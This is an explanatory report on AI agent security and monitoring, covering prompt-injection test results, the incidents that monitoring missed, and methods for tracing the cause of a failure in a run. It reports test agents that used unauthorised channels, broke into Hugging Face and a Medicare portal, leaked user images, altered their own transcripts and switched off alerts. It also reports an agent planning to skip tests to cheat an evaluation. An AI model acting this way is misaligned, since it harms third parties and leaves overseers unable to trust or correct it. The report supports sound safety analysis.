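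Trajectory Labs also ran the models without a reviewer. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 19.03%, so Auto-review seems to have stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The Claude models' average was 0.09%, which is two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three faced 720. The test is good evidence that the Claude models resist this kind of attack, but it can't show how much auto mode adds, because almost no attacks succeeded without it.

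The test supports only a rough comparison between the companies. Anthropic paid for it, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review afterwards. Both products used browser tools made by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks, so those safeguards could matter. The 42 successes may also come from as few as five scenarios.

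Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. Such attacks might work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make Anthropic's result more impressive. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models against the weaknesses of Opus 4.7. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the users' tasks the agents finished, so its results have no equivalent of AgentDojo's second score.

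Zero successes also don't mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 720 attempts, this limit is about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who reached a million agents would succeed against about 4,000 of them. But ten attempts at the same scenario are far from independent, because a model that resists a planted email once will usually resist it again. Counting scenarios instead gives an n of 72 and a limit of about 4%, or 40,000 agents in a million. Garby and colleagues similarly treat their 141 runs as evidence about only 47 pairs. The true rate for the attacks in this test is probably well below 4%, but the test can't establish that.

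The formula also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but a real attacker would look for one that works on the current product. Adaptive attackers have beaten many published filters, which is why Christodorescu and colleagues consider defences brittle if they depend on a model recognising malicious instructions. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published its results, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode with Opus 5. Rehberger claims the attack works 80% of the time.

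That claim and the zero in 720 can both be true, because Trajectory Labs measured how often a set of existing attacks worked, while Rehberger looked for a new one. For someone deciding whether to let an agent read her mail, the average success rate matters if most attackers copy old attacks, but the best attack matters more if one person can find it and sell it to other attackers.

### What would settle it

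A larger test of the same kind would be of limited help. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 attacks succeed, a company would need to run about 30,000 independent scenarios with no successful attacks, and an attacker could still invent a scenario that the test didn't cover.

Measuring how much work a successful attack takes would be more informative. An independent body could give several skilled teams the current products, a few months and prize money, then test each team's best attack on agents that the team hadn't practised on. After the company repaired the weaknesses, the teams would start again. If each round took longer and most teams eventually failed, OpenAI's confidence in quick repairs would look justified. If the teams still needed only a week after a year of repairs, David C's view would look much more plausible. The agents should also have ordinary tasks to finish during the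 test, as they do in AgentDojo.

Designs like CaMeL need a different test, because the main doubt about them is whether people would tolerate their restrictions. Researchers could collect a large sample of real requests, with users' permission, and measure the share that the agent completes without asking the user to lift a restriction. If that share were near the 37.5% from the banking tasks, users would probably learn to lift restrictions without reading them, as many already do with approval prompts. If it reached 95%, there would be little reason to leave mail and payments protected only by filters.

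Companies could also publish how many successful attacks on their users they confirm each year, and how they look for them. Willison has predicted a "challenger disaster" for coding agents in 2026, a reference to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after earlier flights had survived the same fault. A year with no reported disaster would be only weak evidence that he was wrong, because users may never find out that their agent leaked a document.

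## Which failures does monitoring miss or find late?

Companies can take months to find out what their agents have done, even when they kept records of it. In the cases below, the fault looked like ordinary variation in quality, staff misjudged a warning, or nobody was looking for that kind of action.

| Case | Setting | Happened | Discovered | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three server faults at Anthropic | Public product | From 5 August 2025 | Inquiry from late August | Full account on 17 September |
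| Three changes to Claude Code | Public product | 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026 | Inquiry from early March, fixes on 7, 10 and 20 April | Full account on 23 April |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Test | Peak on 11–13 July 2026 | By OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Access to Medicare statistics | Test | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | Late September |
| Posting of 53 users' images | Internal training and testing | OpenAI won't say | Not stated | 25 September 2026 |

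Only the two Anthropic cases involved products that the public was using. The other three are evidence of how a company learns what its agents did, but not of how often a dot or Muse misbehaves.

### Quality losses that users noticed first

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an inquiry only when they became more frequent late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

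- From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to the way Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16%.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
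- In late August, new code for choosing each next word exposed an older fault that could remove the likeliest word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault, and Anthropic had just removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the cause.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

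Anthropic runs benchmarks and releases changes to a small group first, but neither precaution caught the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which kept its test scores up. Privacy protections also made the faults harder to reproduce, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Engineers had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes, so when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's routine change.

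A fault like this can have little effect on an average. Suppose Claude fails 20% of graded tasks on the right servers and 30% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate rises from 20% to 20.08%. By the formula for staged releases, a company would need nearly 4 million graded tasks in each group to detect that increase. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take only about 290 tasks from each, but someone would first have to think of making that comparison.

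On 12 September 2025, Anthropic told users on its status page (*Model output quality*) that it had identified the causes of a decline in quality. It promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of the systems that serve users. But six months later, users again noticed a decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this later decline to three changes, which also affected Cowork.

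On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, because it sometimes reasoned so long that it seemed frozen. Tests had shown a slight loss of quality, so this was more a misjudgement about what users wanted than a failure of detection. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of testing had found no problem with it, but one of a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after adding it.

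The change of 26 March is the most worrying for agents. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again at every turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users saw Claude repeat itself and pick odd tools. The fault got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

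Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the complaints nine days before Anthropic published its explanation. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted specific examples allowed it to find and fix the problems. This is a good reason to make complaining easy, but complaints only help with faults that bother people.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT model that agreed with users too readily. According to FXStreet (2025), the company had expected "a fairly subtle update" and planned specific tests for flattery only afterwards. People who enjoy being agreed with are unlikely to report it as a fault.

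### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The following dates come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*:

- Late May: a team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online when they aren't allowed to.
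- 27 June: a security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to agents that are using the message board to move through the network. They decide that the test can continue.
- 11–13 July: the attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: a monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert, about unusual activity involving identities and access.
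- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible. It says so publicly the next day.

OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own models. However, one of OpenAI's tools had raised an alert two weeks before the peak. A more sensitive tool wouldn't have helped if staff had still let the test go on. They needed a rule that agents caught using an unauthorised channel must stop until someone understands why they used it.

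Such a rule would sometimes stop harmless work. In a test, the company would lose only some computing time, but stopping a public agent can leave a user without a flight. The test also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its public products, so the same behaviour might have been detected sooner in a public product.

### Actions nobody was looking for

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model searching for answers during an evaluation got into a portal of non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. No one has reported that this triggered an alert. OpenAI says the model reached no personal health records, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

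Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on government documents that became public on 23 November. OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, and someone there read the email the next day. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

The portal's owner hadn't noticed the breach either. An Australian parliamentary inquiry heard on 6 October that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). This seems plausible, because an agent reading a page of health statistics looks much like one doing ordinary research. To tell them apart, a monitor would need to know that the page was closed to the public.

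OpenAI found the breach in a review of old records that it began after the Hugging Face attack. The same review uncovered the 53 images, which agents in its research environment had posted to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, reports that OpenAI would not say when this happened, only that it was before the company added safeguards in response to the Hugging Face attack.

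The 53 private images that OpenAI says agents leaked came from ChatGPT accounts whose owners had let the company train on their data. OpenAI had already removed the account details to protect the owners from curious employees, so it says it can't tell whose images they were. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), OpenAI can't notify those users, who will probably never learn that their pictures were online.

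The known total grew as the review went on. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) cites a Reuters report of roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations, and by 6 October more than 100, with about 50 petabytes of data under review. The September report counts incidents while the later figures count organisations, and one incident can affect several organisations. A notice doesn't always mean serious harm. In one case Constantin describes, the models had read US Census data with developer keys that anyone could find.

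Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had also reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" without finding a similar breach, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. An earlier Anthropic audit of 141,006 test runs had found breakouts by its own models. Irregular, a testing company, told OpenAI on 29 July that a wrong setting had connected some tests to the internet. In one test, the target's invented name turned out to be a real web address.

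Neither of the two companies learned the full extent of its breakouts from an alarm, though OpenAI's tools did raise alerts in June and July. The Next Web therefore went a little too far when it wrote in September that manual audits and outside researchers had found all the breakouts at the two companies and that automated detection had found none.

OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. KBC reports that this allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, compared with 84 days for Medicare. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the argument for monitoring models and fixing failures quickly, because OpenAI by then knew what to look for. A new kind of failure could still take months to notice.

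None of these actions came from a public agent. Conrad Stosz of the research group Transluce told Mills that a business user's agent could plausibly reveal sensitive information while following an instruction, which is a reasonable worry but still a prediction.

### Wrong results that look right

A silent failure is a wrong result that looks right, so it produces no error and no complaint. Suppose a user asks her agent to find the cheapest electricity plan. The agent reads four companies' prices correctly but leaves out one company's fixed monthly charge, and recommends that company. Every page loads and every tool call succeeds. She thanks the agent and switches to the plan, which costs her $90 a year more than the cheapest one. A model that grades the trace will find a sensible comparison and miss the mistake unless it recalculates the totals from the original prices.

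Complaints can also make a company repair the wrong thing first. In this invented example, a service completes 100 million tasks a day:

| | Obvious failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | 1 task in 100,000 | 1 task in 1,000 |
| Failures a day | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of affected users who complain | 50% | 0.2% |
| Complaints a day | 500 | 200 |

The obvious failure produces more than twice as many complaints, although the silent one is 100 times as common.

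Better models may make failures harder to detect, because an agent that corrects its obvious mistakes leaves mostly plausible ones. Anthropic's 2025 faults already went undetected partly because Claude recovered so well from mistakes.

A company can look for silent failures by having people redo a random sample of tasks, including those that nobody complained about. This is slow. If checking a task takes 20 minutes and one in 1,000 is wrong, a team would need about 10,000 hours to find 30 failures. Ordinary software can do narrower checks much faster, such as recalculating the yearly cost of every plan an agent recommends. But somebody has to anticipate a kind of mistake before they can write a check for it.

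### What incident databases count

Public databases of AI incidents can't fill this gap, because they mostly collect what somebody has already reported. The OECD's monitor, for example, uses AI to classify news articles. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) counts as an incident a brief fault in uploading files that caused only inconvenience. An agent that cost 100,000 people $90 each would not appear until somebody noticed and a journalist wrote about it.

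The number of failures recorded in a database depends on how many happen, what share of them get noticed and what share of those get reported. If failures fell by half while the share reported rose fourfold, the count would double, and readers might conclude that agents were getting more dangerous.

A chart of incidents by report date would show many in September 2026, probably mainly because OpenAI had started searching for incidents and publishing them. A company that never searched its logs would have fewer on record. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under a new disclosure framework, which OpenAI published that month. The Medicare breach also became public in September, three months after it happened.

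These databases also don't usually record how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their counts. They can still show that a kind of failure is possible, and a company can turn their entries into tests.

### Finding failures in stored records

In defence of monitoring, OpenAI did find the Medicare breach and the images in records it had kept. The evidence was there in June, and the right search would have found it. This is a strong reason to keep traces. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, the record of the Medicare breach would have disappeared weeks before 12 August. Its review goes back to November 2025, so it must have kept at least some records for about eleven months.

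However, these cases can't show what share of failures such a review finds, because nobody knows how many it missed. Reviewers also can't read everything. If OpenAI's 50 petabytes were all text, having a model read it once would cost more than $1 billion, assuming roughly four bytes per token (the word fragments that models process) and a price of ten cents per million tokens. Reviewers therefore have to search for particular signs first, such as contact with an unexpected web address. This kind of search can find a breach of a government portal but would miss an electricity plan with a missing charge.

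The records also have to be kept where the agent can't change them. Forlini reports that some of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack altered transcripts of their own earlier activity. Alerts need the same protection. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that agents switched some alerts off and that OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" for this.

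Keeping every trace from public agents for a year would mean storing people's letters and bank pages for that long. A company could keep the full text for a few weeks and, for much longer, a short record of the tools an agent used, the addresses it contacted and the amounts it paid. A record of addresses might have been enough to find the Medicare breach. It would not show that an agent had bought the wrong thing, because it would not include what the user asked for.

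### Planted failures and outside access

A company could measure how much its monitoring misses by planting failures. It would run agents on simulated accounts, have some of them make chosen mistakes, and mix their traces with real ones without telling the monitoring team. The mistakes should include obvious ones, plausible ones and some of a kind the team has never seen. The company would then record what share the team found and how long it took.

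Suppose a company plants 200 wrong purchases and its team finds 120, a detection rate of 60%, give or take about seven percentage points. If the team also finds 300 real wrong purchases in the same period, the true number is probably about 500. This estimate holds only if the real mistakes are as easy to find as the planted ones, so the company should copy real cases as closely as it can. It should also report each kind of failure separately, because a combined rate could hide that the team finds nearly every email to a wrong address but almost no wrong sums.

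Apollo Research did something similar when it put invented attacks into records of coding sessions, but that tested auto mode's decisions on single actions. Anthropic has also tried its code review tool on the change that caused the fault of 26 March. Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, which the testers already knew about.

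Outsiders also need access to the logs, because a company that plants failures to test its own monitoring can choose ones that are easy to detect. The best precedent is the Hugging Face attack, after which OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The two organisations found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas most media had reported that they were trying to get the answers.

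But OpenAI asked the outside group to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. The measurement would be fair only if the group chose the dates and drew the sample of traces itself. With a public agent, it could work on the company's computers and take away only its counts, so no user's mail would have to leave the company.

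## Can the cause of a failure be read from the record of a run?

The trace of a run shows what the agent did, but when a run fails, the best published method for reading traces identifies the step that caused the failure only a third to a half of the time on a standard benchmark. Rerunning the agent with one thing changed gives better evidence of the cause, though this may be impossible once the agent has spent money or sent messages.

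### Where a failure shows and where it starts

An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can carry on after a mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. Suppose an agent reads the date on a wedding invitation as 12 June instead of 21 June. It then compares hotels carefully and books a good one for the wrong week. The guest notices the wrong dates on the booking, but the mistake happened when the agent read the invitation.

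An agent's success can depend heavily on earlier work. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports an experiment called ChainSWE, in which coding agents had to fix several bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each repair from a correct copy of the project, and 36.5% when they had to build on whatever the earlier repairs had left behind.

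### Two definitions of the decisive step

Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the agent and the step responsible for a failure. They define the responsible step in two ways, and which step counts as responsible can depend on the definition used.

One picks the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use this earliest-correction definition. In simplified notation, let S(r) be 1 if a run r succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let r[t] be the run that results if somebody corrects step t and lets the agents continue from there. Then the decisive step is

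t_fix = min { t : S(r[t]) = 1 }

The other definition picks the earliest step after which every continuation fails. It comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. If r≤t is the run up to and including step t, and c is anything that could follow it, this point of no return is

t_lost = min { t : S(r≤t followed by c) = 0 for every possible c }

Suppose a shop handles refunds with a lookup agent, a checking agent and payment software. The software pays each refund unless the checking agent stops it. A customer named Maria Lopez asks for a refund, and the lookup agent picks another customer with the same name.

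| Step | What happens | Would correcting it have saved the refund? | Could a later step still have saved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lookup agent picks the wrong customer | Yes | Yes, the check |
| 2 | The checking agent skips its check | Yes | No |
| 3 | The software pays the wrong customer | It had no error to correct | No |

Under the earliest-correction definition, the cause is the lookup, because correcting either agent's mistake would have made the refund correct and the lookup came first. Under the point-of-no-return definition, it is the skipped check, because the system could still have caught the mistake until then. The shop can fix both, but it should probably start by making payment impossible without a completed check, since that would also catch wrong customers from sources other than the lookup.

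Both definitions are hard to apply in some cases. Suppose a system has no checking agent, and one step picks the wrong customer for a refund while another enters the wrong amount. Correcting either mistake alone would still leave a wrong refund, so no step meets the earliest-correction definition. The point of no return is hard to locate because a model picks its words partly at random. There is always some chance that a later agent will notice the mistake, so taken literally, the definition would often place that point at the very end of the run. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking whose job it was to catch the error, which is a judgement about roles as much as about causes.

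Even experts disagree about which agent and which step caused a failure. Chen and colleagues asked three people with experience of building agent systems to label failed runs. Before the three discussed the doubtful cases and settled on one answer, their agreement was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The Who&When benchmark

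Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a language model can find the decisive step by reading a log. It contains 184 logs of failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer questions that required web searches and several steps of reasoning. Magentic-One, a team whose designers set its roles by hand, produced 58 of the logs, and teams assembled automatically by the program CaptainAgent produced the other 126. For each log, experts agreed on which agent and step caused the failure.

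The benchmark's creators tried three ways of presenting a log to a model:

- **Whole log:** the model gets everything at once and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model gets one more step at a time and stops when it thinks it has reached the mistake.
- **Halving:** the model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best automated method in the original study identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Liao and colleagues give later figures, in percentages, for each part of the benchmark, some from their own reruns and some from other papers. In the table, CHIEF is the method that was previously best at finding the step, and "error propagation" is Liao and colleagues' own method.

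| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Halving | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| Error propagation | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

On the CaptainAgent logs, all three of the original methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step that caused the failure. One possible reason is that halving requires several correct choices in a row. In a log of 128 steps, the model must choose the correct half seven times, and if it were right 80% of the time, it would get all seven right only about 21% of the time. A model that reads step by step may also stop too early, at a mistake the agents later corrected.

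### Following an error through the run

Liao and colleagues' method starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied its information. A model then goes forwards through those steps and marks where an error enters, where agents pass it on and where somebody corrects it. Separately, the method looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. It narrows the possible causes to at most four, and the model judges which one, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

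Most of the method's accuracy in finding the step seems to come from tracing the error. Without tracing, that accuracy fell from 32.8% to 1.7% on the Magentic-One logs and from 50% to 13.5% on the others. The gain over the three original methods is large, but other researchers had already achieved most of it. GraphTracer, a specially trained model from 2025, found the right step in 28.0% of the Magentic-One logs and 44.4% of the others. The gain over CHIEF is uncertain because it amounts to two of the 58 Magentic-One logs (3.45 percentage points) and five or six of the 126 others (4.4 points).

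The method also has written rules for recurring disputes about responsibility, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a bad plan or the one that carried it out. These rules help its answers match the experts', but that isn't quite the same as finding causes, because neither the experts nor the method corrected a step and reran the agents to see what would happen.

### What fuller traces add

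The Who&When benchmark records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. If a checking agent approved a refund, for example, the log doesn't show whether it had received the customer's order number. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases, developers cannot reliably find the cause of the failure from the agents' outputs alone.

They built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems, and recorded each agent's full input as well as its output. A model that could look up individual steps in the trace then did as follows:

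| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its settings | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Fuller traces improved the model's accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure by about three quarters, but it was still wrong in 70% of cases. The model was also given the correct answer to the original task or, for coding tasks, the test results. Without these, its accuracy for the step fell to 26%. A company investigating a customer's complaint often has neither.

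### Training a model on labelled failures

In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small specialised model instead of prompting a large one. The model treats the steps before and after an action separately, because earlier steps help to show whether the action was wrong and later ones show what it led to. It also takes into account which agent acted and what else that agent did.

On 790 test runs, ASCon found the right step in 63.3% of cases and the right agent in 81%, compared with 52.7% and 75.2% for the best earlier method. But the training and test runs came from the same collection. When Jiang and colleagues tried ASCon on Who&When without further training, it found the right step in only 20.1% of cases.

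ASCon was more useful when its estimates were given to another model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large general model, found the right step in 22.3% of the Who&When cases by itself and 43.5% when it also received ASCon's estimates. Perhaps a large model can choose between a few candidate steps but has difficulty finding them in a long log.

ASCon's test set extends one that *AgenTracer* introduced, with labels that came from rerunning failed runs and from planting faults. *Who&When Pro* also uses planted faults. It replayed the successful beginning of a run exactly, inserted one error and let the run continue, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. The labels are more certain than experts' opinions, but a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent makes by itself.

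### Enough for repair but not for blame

For natural failures in systems they weren't trained on, methods now correctly identify the step that caused the failure in about 30% to 50% of cases, and the agent responsible in about 65% to 75%. The benchmarks differ in their definitions and in the help the model gets, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Many of the figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a stronger model might do better.

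A method that often picks the wrong step can still help with repairs. Jiang and colleagues write that developers often need anywhere from several minutes to tens of minutes to diagnose one run by hand. A tool that suggests three likely steps saves some of that time, and a wrong suggestion does little harm because the developer can test a fix before releasing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a method that found the right step only 36.2% of the time but still led to tested fixes that improved task success by 22.4% on average.

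A company with many similar failures can also pool the tool's suggestions. If the tool identifies the true step in a third of 50 cases and its other guesses are scattered, the true step will still be the most common suggestion. Pooling won't help if the tool keeps picking the same wrong step, and there is some evidence that tools do this. In Magentic-One's runs, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was 52% when the decisive step came in the last third of the run and 8% when it came in the first third. A tool with that weakness will tend to point developers to the symptom rather than the cause.

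Blame usually has to be assigned one case at a time, with no second attempt. A method that identifies the right component two thirds of the time would put the blame on the wrong one in a third of cases. The result would also depend on how the method defines the cause of a failure, and the suppliers of the lookup agent and the checking agent would each prefer the definition that blames the other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises keeping people involved in attribution, which seems right even when the aim is only to repair the system.

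### Rerunning from a saved state

A trace can show that something happened before a failure, but not that it caused the failure. For example, a skipped or careless check may not be why a run failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that MAST, a well-known list of the ways teams of agents fail, reports such problems frequently in successful runs too.

Counting how often something appears in failed runs doesn't show that it caused the failures, even across many traces. In a collection of attacks on agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no clear difference in how dangerous the delivery routes were after adjusting for other differences. Replies from online services had delivered 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also delivered the attack in 84.6% of the labelled tasks.

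Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to back up a claim about causes by replay. The refund could work like this:

1. The shop restores the conversation, files and customer records to their state just before the lookup.
2. It runs the agents from there 100 times with nothing changed. In this invented example, they pay the wrong customer 30 times.
3. It runs them another 100 times with one change, which is that the lookup tool also returns each customer's postcode. Now they pay the wrong customer twice.
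4. It concludes that the missing postcode was responsible for most of these errors.

Many runs are necessary because the agents' outputs vary. The refund went to the right person in 70 of the unchanged runs, so a single success after adding the postcode would have shown very little.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of change to what an agent has in its history. Each tests a different explanation for the refund:

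| Change to the history | What it could test |
|---|---|
| Replace the wrong customer number with the right one | Whether the later steps would otherwise have worked |
| Keep the wrong number but attribute it to the user instead of the lookup agent | Whether the checking agent trusted it because of its source |
| Replace the earlier conversation with harmless text of the same length | Whether the content mattered or only the length |
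| Put a wrong number into a run that went well | Whether that error is enough to cause the failure |

The restored state also has to match the original, and this is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a test environment in which tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one test and 20% in another. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher. The saved copies had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Saving that position too removed every difference.

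This test shows that comparing restored copies with one another isn't a sufficient check. But the differences never changed the final result, and the test used no language model, so it doesn't show how much such gaps mislead people about real agents. Companies that rent a model over the internet may be unable to repeat a run exactly, and would have to compare failure rates instead.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that replay is better for testing suspected steps than for finding them. Their system picked up to three suspect steps by reading the trace, reran each with the error removed and checked the next three steps. Accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure rose from 30.3% to 33.3% with the answer key, and from 26.1% to 27.6% without it. Replay couldn't help when that step wasn't among the suspects. Three steps are too few to show whether the whole task would have succeeded,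 but the researchers chose a short window because longer reruns vary more for unrelated reasons.

### When the outside world has changed

Replay is much harder if the error changed something outside the conversation. Suppose the shop restarts its agents after the payment but corrects the customer number in their notes. The agents then have notes about one Maria Lopez and a bank record of a payment to the other, a combination that never occurred in the real run. What they do next is little evidence of what caused the original failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend starting the replay before the event, or changing the history and the records together.

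The shop can restore its own records but not the earlier state of a bank, an airline or a friend's mailbox. A flight that cost $200 on Thursday may have sold out, and the friend has already read the message. The shop also can't send real refunds 200 times to see what happens, so it needs a simulated payment service that behaves like the real one.

It could also play back the replies that outside services gave the first time. This works only while the agent sends the same requests. If the change makes it search for something new, no recorded reply exists, and this tends to happen when the change matters. Agents that work on code in a closed environment are therefore much easier to investigate this way than agents that shop or answer mail.

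### An agent's own account

A user whose agent has just caused serious damage will probably ask it why, as Crane did after losing PocketOS's database. The answer is weak evidence of the cause, because the model writes it afterwards from the text of the conversation, much as another model could if given the same text. The explanation may therefore not match the computation that produced the action. An angry question can also make the model more likely to confess.

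Models may be especially poor at finding their own mistakes. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, researchers gave models a wrong claim about maths or logic, presenting it in the same words either as the model's own earlier thought or as something from a user, a tool or stored memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from one of the other sources. An agent reviewing its own run might overlook an error for the same reason.

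Reasoning that a model writes before it acts deserves more weight. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an OpenAI agent whose reasoning contained a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests. But the paper warns that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and that training can make it less informative. When researchers penalised models for reasoning about cheating, the models could learn to hide it.

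An agent's account can still be useful as a lead. If the agent writes that it guessed which disk a command would delete, an investigator can search the trace for a call that checked. If there was none, the trace supports part of the account, that the agent didn't check. Replaying the run with a check added could help test whether it would have changed the agent's decision.

### What a trace must hold

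Ezell and colleagues list the information that investigators need, grouped into activity logs, system documentation and tool information. Applied to the refund, their list looks roughly like this:

| Record | Contents | What it could reveal about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | The developer's standing instructions, the user's request, everything the model received, its reasoning, its actions, and the times | Whether the lookup returned both customers |
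| System | The exact versions of the model and the software around it, their settings, and a log of changes | Whether a recent update removed the check |
| Tools | Each tool's version, instructions, access rights, errors, and state before and after use | Whether the lookup tool returned only the first match |

The activity log should cover the software around the model as well as the model itself. If that software cut off a long list of customers before passing it to the model, the model may have chosen sensibly from the names it received.

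*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that incident reports should record the identity used for each tool call. This helps distinguish an agent that was given too much access from one that got around the controls. At PocketOS, a call made with Crane's token would have looked like a request from Crane unless something else in the record pointed to the agent.

No single company holds the full record of a run. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that a deployer's logs are better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's logs may be more informative about the effects of the tool itself.

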